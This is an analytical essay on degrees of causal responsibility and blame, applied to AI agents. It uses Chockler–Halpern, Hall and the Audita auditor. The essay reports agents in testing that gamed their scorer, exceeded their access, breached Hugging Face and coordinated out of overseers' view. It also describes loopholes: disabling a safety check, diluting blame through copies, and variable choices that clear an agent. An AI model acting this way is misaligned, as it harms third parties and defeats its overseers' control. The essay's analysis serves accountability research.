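So far the answer has always been yes or no, with "part of a cause" in between. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, every supporter is a cause of the victory under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, just as every supporter would be in a 6–5 win. Yet in the 6–5 vote each supporter could have changed the result alone. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number for the difference. The degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome is

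1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables one has to change before the outcome hinges on the act. An act that isn't a cause has degree 0. They used the 2001 definition of a cause, which allows such changes.

In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other supporters have to switch sides before one supporter's vote decides the result, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, the degree is 1/501. When the agent and the script delete the table together, the agent's deletion makes a difference only if the script is stopped, and vice versa, so k is 1 and each has degree 1/2.

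The midnight script is harder to score. Holding SD at its actual value of 0 requires no changes, so k is 0 and the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. But if one refuses to consider a world in which the scheduled script finds the table and leaves it alone, one has to take the script off the schedule. That is one change, so the agent's degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two answers for Suzy's rock, and think that 1/2 captures a significant intuition about Billy's backup throw.

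Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 vote they add up to 6, because each degree measures how close one act came to being decisive, and several acts can be decisive at once. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the numbers don't behave like probabilities.

Dividing a fixed bill requires shares that add up to the total. The Shapley value, from game theory, provides them. The calculation covers every order in which the contributors' acts could be added one at a time. Each contributor's share is the fraction of those orders in which their act first brings about the outcome.

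| Case | Degree of responsibility, each | Sum of degrees | Shapley share, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Vote of 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| Two simultaneous deletions | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fire that needs both match and lightning | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Fire that needs only one of them | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows show the drawback of this tidiness. The Shapley value gives the match and the lightning half each whether both were needed to start the fire or either was enough, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases, as the degree of responsibility was meant to do.

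Friedenberg and Halpern used the Shapley value in 2019 for a related problem. When thousands of agents each add a tiny amount to a harm, each gets almost no blame under definitions for single agents, though the group is clearly to blame. According to Utrecht University, they first determine the group's blame and then divide it, and they prove that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the whole, agents in the same position get equal shares, and larger contributions get larger shares. Other researchers have adapted the Shapley value to sequences of decisions.

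Both methods depend on the underlying definition of a cause, and the 17–2 vote from the previous section, Jonathan Livengood's 2013 example, exposes a problem with the definition Chockler and Halpern used. Under that definition, B's two voters are causes of A's victory only because a third candidate, C, is on the ballot, though nobody votes for C. Each of A's supporters has degree 1/8, because seven others would have to switch to B first. Each of B's voters has degree 1/9, because eight of A's supporters would have to switch to C first. People who voted against A therefore have nearly as much responsibility for A's victory as people who voted for A. The 2015 definition avoids this because it does not count B's voters as causes.

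Responsibility in this sense also does not depend on what anybody knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before it acted, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. If the maintenance agent thought there was an even chance that the script would delete the table at the same moment, its blame would be 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1, or 3/4. One can also calculate blame from what an agent should have known, which is often what a court cares about.

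### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that many agents had impossible exercises, wanted to trick the scoring program, and hoped that Hugging Face held clues about how that program worked.

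Unlike voters, the agents didn't all contribute equally. One that named itself PHASEONE10841 set up the main message board and prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials. Agent 38148c found working credentials on 10 July, and early the next day it found the first way to extract data from the company's servers. That afternoon JAN183411 was the first to run its own commands on those servers, and it later coordinated other agents. Hundreds of others joined in behind them. A successor to PHASEONE10841 had organised much of the earlier work on the board but was not a main coordinator of the attack.

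38148c looks like a cause of the break-in by preemption. It quite possibly fails the but-for test, because other agents were also looking for credentials, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents finding exposed Hugging Face credentials in an unrelated experiment in May. But 38148c found a way in first, and if we hold fixed that no other agent in the July runs had found one, the attack depends on what 38148c did. The same argument applies to JAN183411.

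Most of the other agents seem to have only a small degree of responsibility for the attack as a whole, like voters in a landslide. An agent that copied a successful step on another server caused the breach of that server, but not the original break-in. OpenAI counts 41 servers on which agents ran commands, so there is more than one outcome to attribute.

Suppose that n interchangeable agents took part in the attack and that m of them would have been enough. Then n − m others have to drop out before one agent's choice determines the outcome, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(n − m + 1). With n = 700, the degree is 1/700 if any one agent could have done it, 1/351 if it took 350, and 1 if it took all of them. The Shapley share is 1/700 in every case. Nobody knows m, so these numbers are only illustrations. METR believes that the agents reached some milestones together that even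 a very long-lived agent couldn't have reached alone, but it also found it hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. If the degree were tiny, a security team could at least conclude that stopping any one agent wouldn't have stopped the attack.

### Whether copies dilute responsibility

Suppose a designer penalizes each agent for a harm in proportion to its degree of responsibility. The penalty for full responsibility is 1,000 points, and an agent gains 5 points by taking part. A single agent that can do the harm alone would lose 995 points, so it stays out. With 700 copies, each able to do the harm alone, each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/700 and its penalty is about 1.4 points, so every copy gains by taking part. The penalties still total 1,000 points, but the copies gain 3,500 points between them before penalties.

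A but-for penalty is the easiest to escape by copying, because two copies acting together are enough to excuse both. Adding copies shrinks each agent's Shapley share even if the harm needs all of them, but it lowers the degree of responsibility only if some are spare. An agent penalised by degree would therefore have an incentive to recruit helpers it doesn't need. Giving the full 1,000-point penalty to every agent that is part of a cause removes this incentive. But the penalties then total 700,000 points for a harm worth 1,000, which could make agents refuse legitimate joint work that carries a small risk.

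At least for training, it is better not to treat the copies as separate causes. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and most or all of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it. Imagining one of them declining while hundreds of its copies carry on isn't very informative. If one variable represents how the research model tends to behave in such a situation, changing that variable removes most of the attackers at once. The model's behaviour would then probably be a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1, and launching more copies wouldn't lower that degree.

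Another reason to look beyond the individual agent is that a penalty on its score would do little to deter it if it is already willing to sacrifice that score. METR found that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores because the results would help the others, and that recruiters sought out agents with little budget left.

Still, the group isn't a single actor, and it can't pay Hugging Face. Some agents on the board didn't join the attack, and a few gave far more orders than the rest. Investigators deciding which step to block next time need to know what 38148c and JAN183411 did, and treating 700 agents as one variable would hide that.

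For liability, the natural unit is the developer. OpenAI passes the but-for test because it launched the agents, but a developer passes that test for everything its agents do, so its particular decisions are more informative. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal server as a message board. According to OpenAI, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that server. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs, and resumed the hacking exercises on 7 July. If OpenAI had kept the exercises paused, the July attack would not have happened, however many agents it would have launched.

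OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the message board at the time. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, this lowers OpenAI's degree of blame if one calculates it from what those leaders knew, but lowers it much less if one calculates it from what they should have known. OpenAI also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent affects how blameworthy OpenAI was, but a company can be liable for carelessness without malice.

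## Counterfactual dependence and causal production

In every case so far, the agent deleted the table itself. Suppose instead that it deletes nothing. A check normally stops the midnight clean-up script from deleting any table that somebody is still using. The check slows the agent's own work, so the agent switches it off. At midnight the script deletes the bookings table, the engineer restores the wrong backup as before, and the clinic loses its bookings.

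This is double prevention, in which an act stops something that would have stopped the outcome. To model it, let A be 1 if the agent switches off the check, and B be 1 if the check blocks the script. S, SD and L stand for the script's place on the schedule, its deletion of the table and the clinic's loss, as before. The equations are:

- B = S ∧ ¬A.
- SD = S ∧ ¬B.
- L = SD.

| Setting | A | S | B | SD | L |
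|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's act passes the but-for test, so every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts it as a cause. But it is a strange cause, because the agent never touched the table and the script ran exactly as it would have if nobody had installed a check.

### Hall's two relations

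In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Ned Hall argued that cases like this seem strange because the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence, in which the outcome would not have happened without the act, and production, in which the act helps to bring the outcome about. De Vreese and Weber, in *Conceptual Analysis of Causation* (2008), call Hall probably the most influential defender of the view that we have more than one concept of causation.

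Hall attaches three principles to production:

- Transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.
- Locality: an unbroken sequence of intermediate causes, continuous in space and time, connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, and not on what else is going on around it.

Suzy's throw fits all three. Her rock travels without a break from her hand to the bottle, and it would have done the same if Billy had stayed at home. But the shattering doesn't depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if hers hadn't. Preemption is therefore a case of production without dependence.

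For the reverse case, Hall puts Suzy in a bomber and Billy in the fighter escorting her. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs her target without knowing about the fight. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the fight took place hundreds of miles away and nothing travelled from there to Suzy or her target, so locality fails. Hall argues that absences, such as the enemy's failure to approach, don't fill the gap, because they needn't be anywhere near Suzy's actual flight path. She might have swerved if the enemy had come.

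Intrinsicness also fails. If the enemy's base had been about to order him home, he would have been no threat to Suzy, and Billy's shot would have made no difference to the bombing, even though the shot and her flight were exactly the same. To save intrinsicness, one would have to say that in the original story the base's plan to send the enemy after a target was itself a cause of the bombing, which Hall calls ridiculous. Combining dependence with transitivity also produces absurd results. For example, it implies that a man who runs to stop a vandal, and trips, is a cause of the vandalism.

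Because intrinsicness fails, someone investigating the clinic's loss can't tell from even a perfect record of what happened whether disabling the check made a difference. They also need to know what the check would have done. If it had been set up to protect the wrong table, it would have let the script through. The agent's command, the script's run and the deletion would look the same in the logs, but the loss would not have depended on the agent.

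Hall also tentatively defines production. A set of events at one moment is sufficient for a later event if the later event would still have happened had only those events occurred. It is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In simple surroundings there is only one minimally sufficient set at each moment, and its members produce the outcome, provided that the sets at different moments fit together. The script's starting up is sufficient for the deletion if nothing else is happening, including any checking, so the agent's command is not in the set. For messier cases, such as Suzy and Billy, Hall looks for a matching process in simpler surroundings, for example Suzy throwing alone. He doesn't say how close the match has to be, though it can't be perfect, because Billy's rock exerts a slight gravitational pull.

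Hall concedes that production seems more central than dependence, since nobody hesitates to call Suzy's rock a cause and some people do hesitate over Billy's shot. But in reply to the objection that only production is causation, he points out that we rely on dependence to explain events and to decide what to do, and those are much of why we look for causes. He also acknowledges that his arguments show only that dependence clashes with the three principles, not that the three belong together, and he treats the grouping as a working hypothesis. *Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler 2025) concludes that none of the main theories of causation gives a complete analysis, although some can complement each other.

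If causation is dependence, absences can be causes too. If a night operator should have switched the check back on and didn't, the loss depends on that omission. A structural model represents the omission as a variable with the value 0, so it doesn't need a separate event of "not switching on the check". But far too many absences qualify as causes this way. Hall's typing depended on the President's not walking in to interrupt him, and also on a meteorite's not hitting his house. Modellers therefore have to choose which absences to include as variables, and they usually choose those where somebody had a duty to act.

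### What people's judgments follow

Hall reports only informal polling, in which people disagreed quite a lot about whether Billy's shot caused the bombing. Psychological experiments support both relations to some degree.

In work published in 2021, Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people animated clips of colliding balls. Some pairs of clips showed the same collision and differed only in what would have happened without it. People's causal judgments differed sharply within those pairs. This is hard to explain if people attend only to production, because the same process took place in both clips.

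In 2010 Tania Lombrozo found that people who think of events as mechanisms are sensitive to both dependence and physical connection. When they think of events in terms of goals or functions, dependence still matters but physical connection matters relatively little. So if the agent switched off the check in order to let the script delete the table, most people would probably call the agent a cause of the loss. They might be less sure if it had switched off the check by accident.

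### The loophole in each relation

The usual impact penalties measure dependence, since they compare outcomes with a do-nothing baseline and take no interest in how the difference arose. The two relations come apart as follows:

| What the agent does | Does the loss depend on it? | Does it help produce the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the table, with no script due | yes | yes |
| Deletes the table an hour before the script | no | yes |
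| Deletes the table at the same moment as the script | no | yes |
| Switches off the check | yes | no |

A penalty based on dependence does not cover the second and third acts, which is the same loophole as in the midnight script example. A penalty based on production covers both acts, but it lets the agent switch off the check and leave the deletion to the script without being penalized for the loss.

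The second loophole looks more dangerous for AI agents. To exploit the first, an agent has to find a harm that would happen anyway, so it adds nothing to the total harm. But an agent with access to permissions, monitoring and backups can reach many safeguards, and removing them can lead to losses that would not otherwise have happened.

Hall gives a more general reason to base decisions on dependence. Suppose you want only that your team win, and it will certainly win if you stay on the bench and probably lose if you play. If production were what mattered, you should play, because only then could you help produce a win, but that is plainly bad advice. Similarly, an agent that wants the clinic to keep its bookings should care about whether they survive, not whether it was the one that deleted them.

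Hall adds the qualification that production matters if it is part of the outcome one cares about. For example, someone may want to take no part in a terrible act that will happen anyway. A designer can likewise describe the bad outcome as "the agent deletes a live table" and penalize that as well as the loss. This penalizes the agent for either dependence or production, which closes both loopholes. But if the extra penalty applied to every change, it would again penalize harmless ones, such as clearing temporary files before the nightly purge, so it works best for a short list of acts that are nearly always bad.

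### Beckers and Vennekens's combination

Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens combined dependence and production in a single definition of causation in 2018. They treat dependence as sufficient but not necessary for causation, and production as necessary but not sufficient. Under their definition, an act is a cause if it produced the outcome and its absence would not have produced the same outcome.

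This works only because the definition uses a broader notion of production than Hall's, one that allows a chain to pass through absences. The script was scheduled and the check did not block it, so the deletion went ahead, and the agent helped produce the loss by switching off the check. If the agent had left the check on, there would have been no loss, so leaving it on could not have produced one. The agent is therefore a cause. When the agent and the script make simultaneous deletions, the definition counts both as causes, because the agent's restraint would have contributed nothing to the script's deletion.

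The condition about absence helps with the railway switch. Flipping the switch helped to produce the train's arrival by one track, but leaving it alone would have helped to produce the arrival by the other, so the flip isn't a cause. But the midnight script has the same structure. If the agent deletes nothing, the script can delete the table partly because the agent left it there. The agent's restraint would then have helped to produce the loss, so the definition wrongly implies that an agent that deleted the table didn't cause its loss.

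Beckers weakened the condition in 2021 to deal with preemption. The absence of the act now prevents the act from counting as a cause only if the absence would have produced the outcome by the same route, and the script is a different route. But where the switch and the script share equations, no definition based only on the equations can count the agent's act as a cause without also counting the switch, so something like Halpern's ranking of normality is still needed.

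### Audita

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) apply production and dependence one after the other to accidents involving several AI agents. Their system, also called Audita, is designed for fleets of robots commanded by language models. It relies on a record in which every message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and a statement of the change it is meant to make.

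In the first step, the production gate, Audita looks for a chain of citations from the harm back to each message and checks that the intended change at each link occurred. A message without such a chain gets a grade of 0 and a note clearing its author of the outcome. A command cancelled before it took effect therefore gets a 0.

Next comes a grade for dependence, using Halpern's 2015 definition. Let X be a minimal set of messages whose removal would have averted the harm, with the variables in the witness W held at their actual values. The grade is

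ρ = 1/(|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of items in each set. An agent gets the highest grade of any such pair in which X includes one of its messages. If the agent and the script delete the table together, X contains both deletions and W is empty, so each gets 1/2, as under Chockler and Halpern's formula.

Audita then replays the incident with X removed and W held fixed. It reports X as a cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a margin set in advance. The replay is exact if the models, random seeds and software are all fixed and replays run one at a time. If the auditor can't fix a commercial model in this way, Audita has to repeat the replay many times and estimate the change in risk.

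Finally, Audita finds a party culpable only if the party was a cause and broke a duty registered before the accident.

Du and Chen prove that their definition picks out the same causes as the NESS test whenever adding a condition to the model can never prevent the harm. The proof starts from the smallest sets of actual conditions that were each enough for the harm, since averting it means removing at least one condition from every set. For the three people leaning on the parked car, any two of whom were enough, the sets are the three possible pairs. Removing one person leaves one pair intact, but removing any two leaves none, so each person belongs to some minimal cause and gets a grade of 1/2. Because a halt prevents harm, Du and Chen keep the assumption true for safeguards by giving a missing halt its own variable, which is 1 when the halt is absent.

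### How well it performed

The first set of experiments used language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner set up each problem, three solvers worked on it, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen ran three batches of 480 cases with deliberately injected faults and measured how far each method's grades were from the true ones. (An error of 0 is perfect.)

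| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model asked to name the culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one suspect at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties, shown the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties, not shown them | 0.159 |

Without the register of duties, Audita did no better than removing one suspect at a time, so the gate and the grade don't explain its lead here. The true grades also took duties into account, which favours a method that does the same. On the smallest model tested, the Shapley value was more accurate than Audita, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111. The most useful result may be that a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 138 of the 145 harmful cases, so a method that names only one culprit would miss at least one other in each of those cases.

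The second set used CulpaBench, a simulated facility with several robots. Du and Chen based its accidents on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita had an error of 0.000 on all five main types, over 300 trials of each. The language model's average error was between 0.303 and 0.343, depending on the prompt. In 300 further accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language model named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

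Audita's perfect score shows only that it applies the definitions correctly, not that the definitions are right. Du and Chen computed the correct answers with separate code but from the same definitions. The accidents were also simulated, and none of the 42 records contained a case of overdetermination, so Du and Chen added such cases from the legal and philosophical literature.

The benchmark also doesn't test preemption of the Suzy and Billy kind. In its version, a supervisor cancels one dangerous command and a later command causes the accident. The first command would have stayed cancelled regardless of the later one, so the accident depends on the later one. Removing one suspected cause at a time also scored 0.000 on these cases, which would have been impossible if a backup cause had been present. With the midnight script, Audita's answer seems to depend on whether the replay includes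 the script. If the script runs, the bookings disappear anyway and the agent's deletion fails the check. If the replay omits the script because the gate removed it, the deletion gets a grade of 1.

Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions: that the auditor can replay the system exactly, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but didn't shift any onto the wrong party. On 184 existing logs that nobody could replay, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for the language model. The search also slows as candidate causes are added, taking about a second with 8 and about a minute with 14.

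### Would the gate clear an agent that disabled a safeguard?

Du and Chen say their two-part test puts Hall's distinction into practice. But Hall thought either relation was enough to make something a cause, whereas Audita requires both. Requiring both is a problem in the case of the agent that only switched off the check.

Suppose the agent's command to the check is on the record. The script acts on its schedule, so the deletion cites the schedule. The check is off and sends nothing, and no other message would cite the agent's command. Because no chain of citations runs from the command to the deletion, the gate removes the command before Audita tests whether the loss depended on it. The agent gets a grade of 0 and a note clearing it of the loss.

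This is an inference from Audita's rules, because no type of accident in CulpaBench has one agent disabling another's safeguard. The situation is not unusual, though. Du and Chen class 11 of their 42 accident records as failures of a safeguard, including guards that somebody had defeated. They also found in their checks that an earlier version of the gate cleared too much, removing halt commands simply because they were halts, even when a badly timed halt had caused the accident.

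The result is particularly odd given how Audita treats omissions. A supervisor who forgets to send a required halt gets a grade of 1, because the missing halt has its own variable, but an agent that switches the supervisor off gets 0. If the agent had a registered duty to leave checks alone, Audita would report that the agent broke the duty but would wrongly report that this made no difference to the clinic.

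Audita can also issue a certificate when one party's departure from a declared standard of behaviour turns an innocent party into a cause. The agent's interference turned the script's blameless owner into a cause of the loss, so a certificate could name the agent if somebody had declared how it should have behaved, although the main verdict would still clear the agent.

A better repair would be to require the script, before deleting anything, to cite either an approval from the check or a status message reporting that the check was off. That status message would cite the agent's command, completing the chain the gate requires. But this works only for safeguards that someone has connected in this way. For the rest, Audita could skip the gate whenever a command changes what a safeguard can do, and go straight to the replay. In the replay, with the check switched back on, the script would stop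 at midnight and the bookings would still be in place.

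## How the variables in the model change the verdict

Audita's answer about the midnight script depended on whether the replay included the script. The Halpern–Pearl definition's verdict similarly depends on which variables the modeller includes. The agent's deletion counted as a cause because one could hold SD, the variable for whether the script deleted the table, at its actual value of 0.

Suppose the modeller leaves SD out. That leaves D for the agent's deletion, S for the script's place on the schedule, and L for the loss. The equation for the loss becomes

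L = D ∨ S

This equation is accurate, since the clinic loses its bookings if either program is going to delete the table. But the same equation also describes two simultaneous deletions, so the definition treats both cases the same way.

| Model | Agent's deletion | Script's place on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| With SD | cause under all three versions | not a cause under any version |
| Without SD | cause under 2001 and 2005; part of a cause under 2015 | cause under 2001 and 2005; part of a cause under 2015 |

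Although the events are the same, under the 2015 version the agent's deletion goes from being a cause to being only part of a joint cause, and the script, which deleted nothing, becomes part of that joint cause too.

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) conclude from cases like this that anyone who claims one event preempted another needs a variable whose value depends on which of them was the actual cause. In a shooting, this variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. For the clinic, it could be a log entry showing that the script found no table. They add that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, and the modeller can in principle check them by intervening. The choice of variables is partly subjective, so the verdicts that depend on it are too.

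### The railway switch in three models

The railway switch shows that it also matters how the variables describe the same fact. There are at least three ways to model the engineer's flip, which sends the train down the right-hand track instead of the left but makes no difference to its arrival:

- One variable records which track the train takes, and the train arrives either way.
- Two variables, LB and RB, record whether the left and right tracks are blocked. The train arrives if the track it takes is clear, and both were clear.
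- Two variables, LT and RT, record whether the train ran on the left and right tracks. The train arrives if it ran on either.

Halpern compared the versions of the definition on all three models. Their answers to whether the flip caused the arrival are as follows:

| Variables | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One track variable | no | no | no |
| Blocked tracks | yes | yes | no |
| Used tracks | yes | yes | yes |

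In the first model, the train always arrives, so nothing counts as a cause of its arrival. In the second, the earlier versions of the definition let us suppose that the left-hand track was blocked, in which case the train arrives only because of the flip. The 2015 version doesn't let us suppose this, because the track was clear. In the third, we can hold LT at its actual value of 0, so without the flip the train is on neither track and doesn't arrive.

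Halpern and Hitchcock prefer the second model to the third, because a train can't be on both tracks at once, whereas each track can be blocked independently. With that choice, the 2015 version gives the answer most philosophers want. It also does better if both tracks are blocked. Suppose a firm has two backup servers, both down, and the agent redirects the nightly backup from the first to the second. The backup fails. Unlike the 2015 version, the earlier versions count the redirection as a cause of the failure, because it would have mattered if the first server had been working.

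### Variables for the mechanism

Adding variables can also turn part of a cause into a cause. In the forest fire where either lightning or a match is enough, the 2015 version counts only the pair as a cause. Halpern adds three variables for whether the fire came about by lightning alone, by the match alone, or by both. Since both occurred, the first two variables are 0. Holding them at 0 and removing the lightning makes the third 0 as well, so there is no fire, and the lightning is now a cause by itself. The same is true of the match.

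But suppose the modeller adds only the variable for the match alone, with these equations:

match alone = ¬lightning ∧ match

fire = lightning ∨ match alone

All three versions then agree that the lightning is a cause and the match is not part of any cause. Halpern considers this result desirable, because a model with this variable is meant for someone who cares whether the lightning was responsible.

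This dependence on the choice of variables looks less like a feature when the people choosing them have something at stake. Suppose the agent and the script delete the clinic's table at the same moment. If the script's author adds a variable for "the script alone deleted the table", only the agent counts as a cause. If the agent's developer instead adds one for "the agent alone deleted the table", only the script does. Both variables are accurate, and neither changes what the model predicts about the deletions and the loss. The first model has the same equations as the model of the midnight script, so adding one variable has turned overdetermination into preemption.

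Halpern and Hitchcock have a rule that might exclude such variables. Under this rule, different variables shouldn't describe logically related events, since it makes no sense to intervene so that Martha says "hello" loudly without saying "hello". Similarly, the script can't have acted alone in deleting the table if the agent deleted it too. But Halpern's own mechanism variables seem to break this rule unless they stand for something separate, such as the intensity of the fire, which is one reading he suggests.

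### Bogus prevention

Even a careful choice of variables may not be enough if the definition looks only at the equations. In an example known as bogus prevention, an assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway, and the victim survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. Let A be 1 if the assassin holds back, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives. Then

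V = A ∨ B

This is the equation for the forest fire, with the antidote in place of the match. Any definition that depends only on the equations must treat the antidote and the match alike, yet people readily call the match a cause of the fire. The 2001 and 2005 versions count the antidote as a cause, and the 2015 version counts it as part of a cause.

The same problem could arise for an agent that earns credit for preventing harm. Suppose the maintenance agent makes a spare copy of the bookings on a night when nobody has scheduled the clean-up script. The bookings survive, as they would have without the copy. If a definition counts the copy as a cause of their survival, the agent would earn credit for guarding against a threat that never existed.

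### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock respond with a ranking by normality, like the one Halpern applies to the railway switch. A world is a complete assignment of values to the variables, and each world has a rank κ, which is higher the less normal the world is. A witness counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one:

κ(witness world) ≤ κ(actual world)

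The witness for the antidote is a world in which the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them, and rank 2 to worlds with both. The actual world has only antidote and the witness world has only poison, so both have rank 1. The witness therefore passes the test of being at least as normal as the actual world, although Halpern and Hitchcock say it is less normal. Their later paper, *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), uses an ordering in which some worlds are incomparable. If these two worlds are incomparable, which Halpern thinks is arguable, the witness fails the test.

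Normality also helps with omissions. In another of Hall's examples, a hospital has 100 doctors, only one of them assigned to Billy, and nobody treats him. His continued illness depends on each doctor's failure to treat him. Halpern and Hitchcock give the actual world rank 2, a world where the assigned doctor treats him rank 1, and a world where some other doctor treats him rank 3. Only the assigned doctor's omission then counts as a cause. Likewise, one could blame the clinic's loss on the operator on duty and not on every engineer who might have dropped in.

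But "normal" can mean what usually happens, what is morally right, what an institution's policy allows, or how a part is supposed to work. Psychologists have found that all of these affect people's causal judgments. In one experiment, a department allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens. People were more likely to count a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's, though the acts were otherwise similar.

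McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, objects that a theory would have to specify which norms matter and how to weigh them when they conflict. She also thinks that if office rules about pens help determine what caused what, causation is no longer a feature of the world independent of us. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that actual causation is partly subjective, but they too worry about giving the modeller so much freedom. A modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness.

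The statistical sense of "normal" seems particularly risky when applied to an AI agent. If the agent deletes live tables every night, deletion is normal in this sense. A world in which the agent leaves the tables alone could then be too abnormal to consider, and the deletions would no longer count as causes.

### The case against defaults

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argued in *Cause without Default* (2017) that the theory doesn't need a distinction between default and deviant events, which is another form of the appeal to normality. They complain that defaults come close to a free parameter, with which a theorist can write in whatever answer seems right. They also argue that the resulting account is psychologically implausible. In their view, the trouble with bogus prevention is a model that omits too much. It needs a variable N for whether the antidote neutralized any poison:

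N = ¬A ∧ B

V = A ∨ N

The antidote is no longer a cause, because it neutralized nothing. The equations are the same as the midnight script's, with the antidote in place of the script.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, agrees that adding the extra variable is arguably the better solution here, but still wants to keep normality. Normality helps with other examples and lets us grade causes, and people do seem to use it. Nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace it.

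One of Hitchcock's examples supports Halpern. This time the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, and the victim survives. Every version counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, since the victim dies if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote. Adding a variable for neutralization doesn't change the verdict, because here the antidote did neutralize the poison. By the same reasoning, an agent that made a spare copy of the bookings would get credit for saving them, even if a script deleted the original only because the copy existed.

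### What would make the verdict stable?

Halpern and Hitchcock's modelling rules exclude some models. A variable needs enough values to describe the relevant differences. If a normal push on a stuck door sets off an alarm but only a hard push opens it, a variable for the push needs three values. The model may also need separate variables for the same thing at different times, such as whether a forest is on fire in May and whether it is on fire in June. These rules give people in a dispute some grounds for criticizing each other's models, but they usually allow several models. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl say that the choice of model depends partly on what it is for.

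Adding detail to a model may never settle whether an event is a cause. Halpern proved in 2014 that, under the 2005 version, one can keep adding variables, each consistent with everything the earlier model predicted, so that the event alternates forever between being a cause and not being one.

The agent's spare copy shows how this can happen. In a model with no threats, the copy has no effect on whether the bookings survive. If one adds a variable for the clean-up script, the copy becomes a cause, because the bookings would have needed it if the script had run. A further variable, for whether anyone restored the table from the copy after a deletion, makes it a non-cause again. A possible disk failure makes it a cause once more, until another variable records whether anyone used the copy after a disk failure, and so on. (Under the 2015 version, the copy alternates between being part of a cause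 and not being part of one.)

Halpern makes verdicts more stable by assuming that any world in which a newly added variable departs from its equation is less normal than the actual world. Under this assumption, if a single event is not a cause, adding variables can't make it one. Adding variables can still turn a cause into a non-cause, so a verdict that the agent caused an outcome is always provisional. For causes with several parts, the answer can also change from no to yes, but it can't go from yes to no and back to yes.

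Halpern admits that this is quite a strong assumption, but he thinks it may be reasonable in practice because the things people leave out of a model usually behave as expected. He proved the result for the 2005 version, and it doesn't carry over well to the 2015 version. The 2015 version counts the agent's deletion as a cause by supposing that the scheduled script left an existing table alone, which departs from SD's equation. If that world is too abnormal to count, the deletion is again only part of a joint cause, and the 2015 version no longer solves the preemption problem.

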